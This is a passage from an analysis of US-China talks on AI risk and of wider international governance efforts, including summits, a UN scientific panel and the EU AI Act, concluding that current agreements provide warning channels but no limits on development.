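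Outside experts disagree about how much the dialogue could achieve. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on cyberattacks, biological threats, military escalation and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that this is too ambitious for now. It recommends regular meetings between technical specialists from both governments that don't require the two sides to trade concessions. Such meetings could continue despite considerable distrust, and the specialists might work out the definitions that the September texts lack. But the meetings could not produce a slowdown, which would require concessions from both sides.

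George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the two governments might start with farm trade because it is much easier than AI or chips, and success there could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Sceptics, such as Trachtenberg on arms control, would reply that the rivals want different world orders and that farm trade will not change this. Yuyuan Tantian was more hopeful after talking to people involved on both sides, but one of them, the California state senator Jerry McNerney, expected federal cooperation to be slow and thought his state could go first. California cannot sign a treaty with China, but it can regulate the many AI companies based there.

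### The rest of the world

Larger groups of governments have also tried to deal with AI. At the first AI summit, in Britain in 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits paid more attention to growth and access. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration.

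In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, and it does not cover military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. By then, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

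China and the United States disagree about whether such bodies should have any authority. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and wants to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, welcomed the September dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, Stan reported. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A pacing agreement that depended on a UN body would therefore have little chance in Washington, but one between the two countries is at least compatible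 with what American officials have said.

Other states have more influence through supply chains and markets than through these meetings. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, so no scheme to track them could work well without both the Netherlands and Taiwan. The American measures of November show that Southeast Asian data centres matter too. The European Union can set conditions for selling in its market. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that release new models in the most capable class there to assess and reduce severe risks. This requirement is legally binding, unlike anything the United States and China have agreed with each other, but it does not limit the pace of development either.

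### Warning without limits

The agreements so far provide for communication, a future warning system and some human involvement in the use of weapons. Neither government has promised to delay a model, cap a training run or allow inspections. The promises about weapons come closest to restraint, but they cover only how armed forces use AI and don't limit how capable it becomes.

Talks can still lead to limits. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline, less than two months before they signed the test ban. But by then they had been negotiating for five years over what to ban and how to check it, and the United States and China have not publicly begun to negotiate over either for AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A shared definition of an incident, with a deadline for reporting one, would be a modest result, but it would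 let each government see for the first time whether the other keeps a specific promise about AI.
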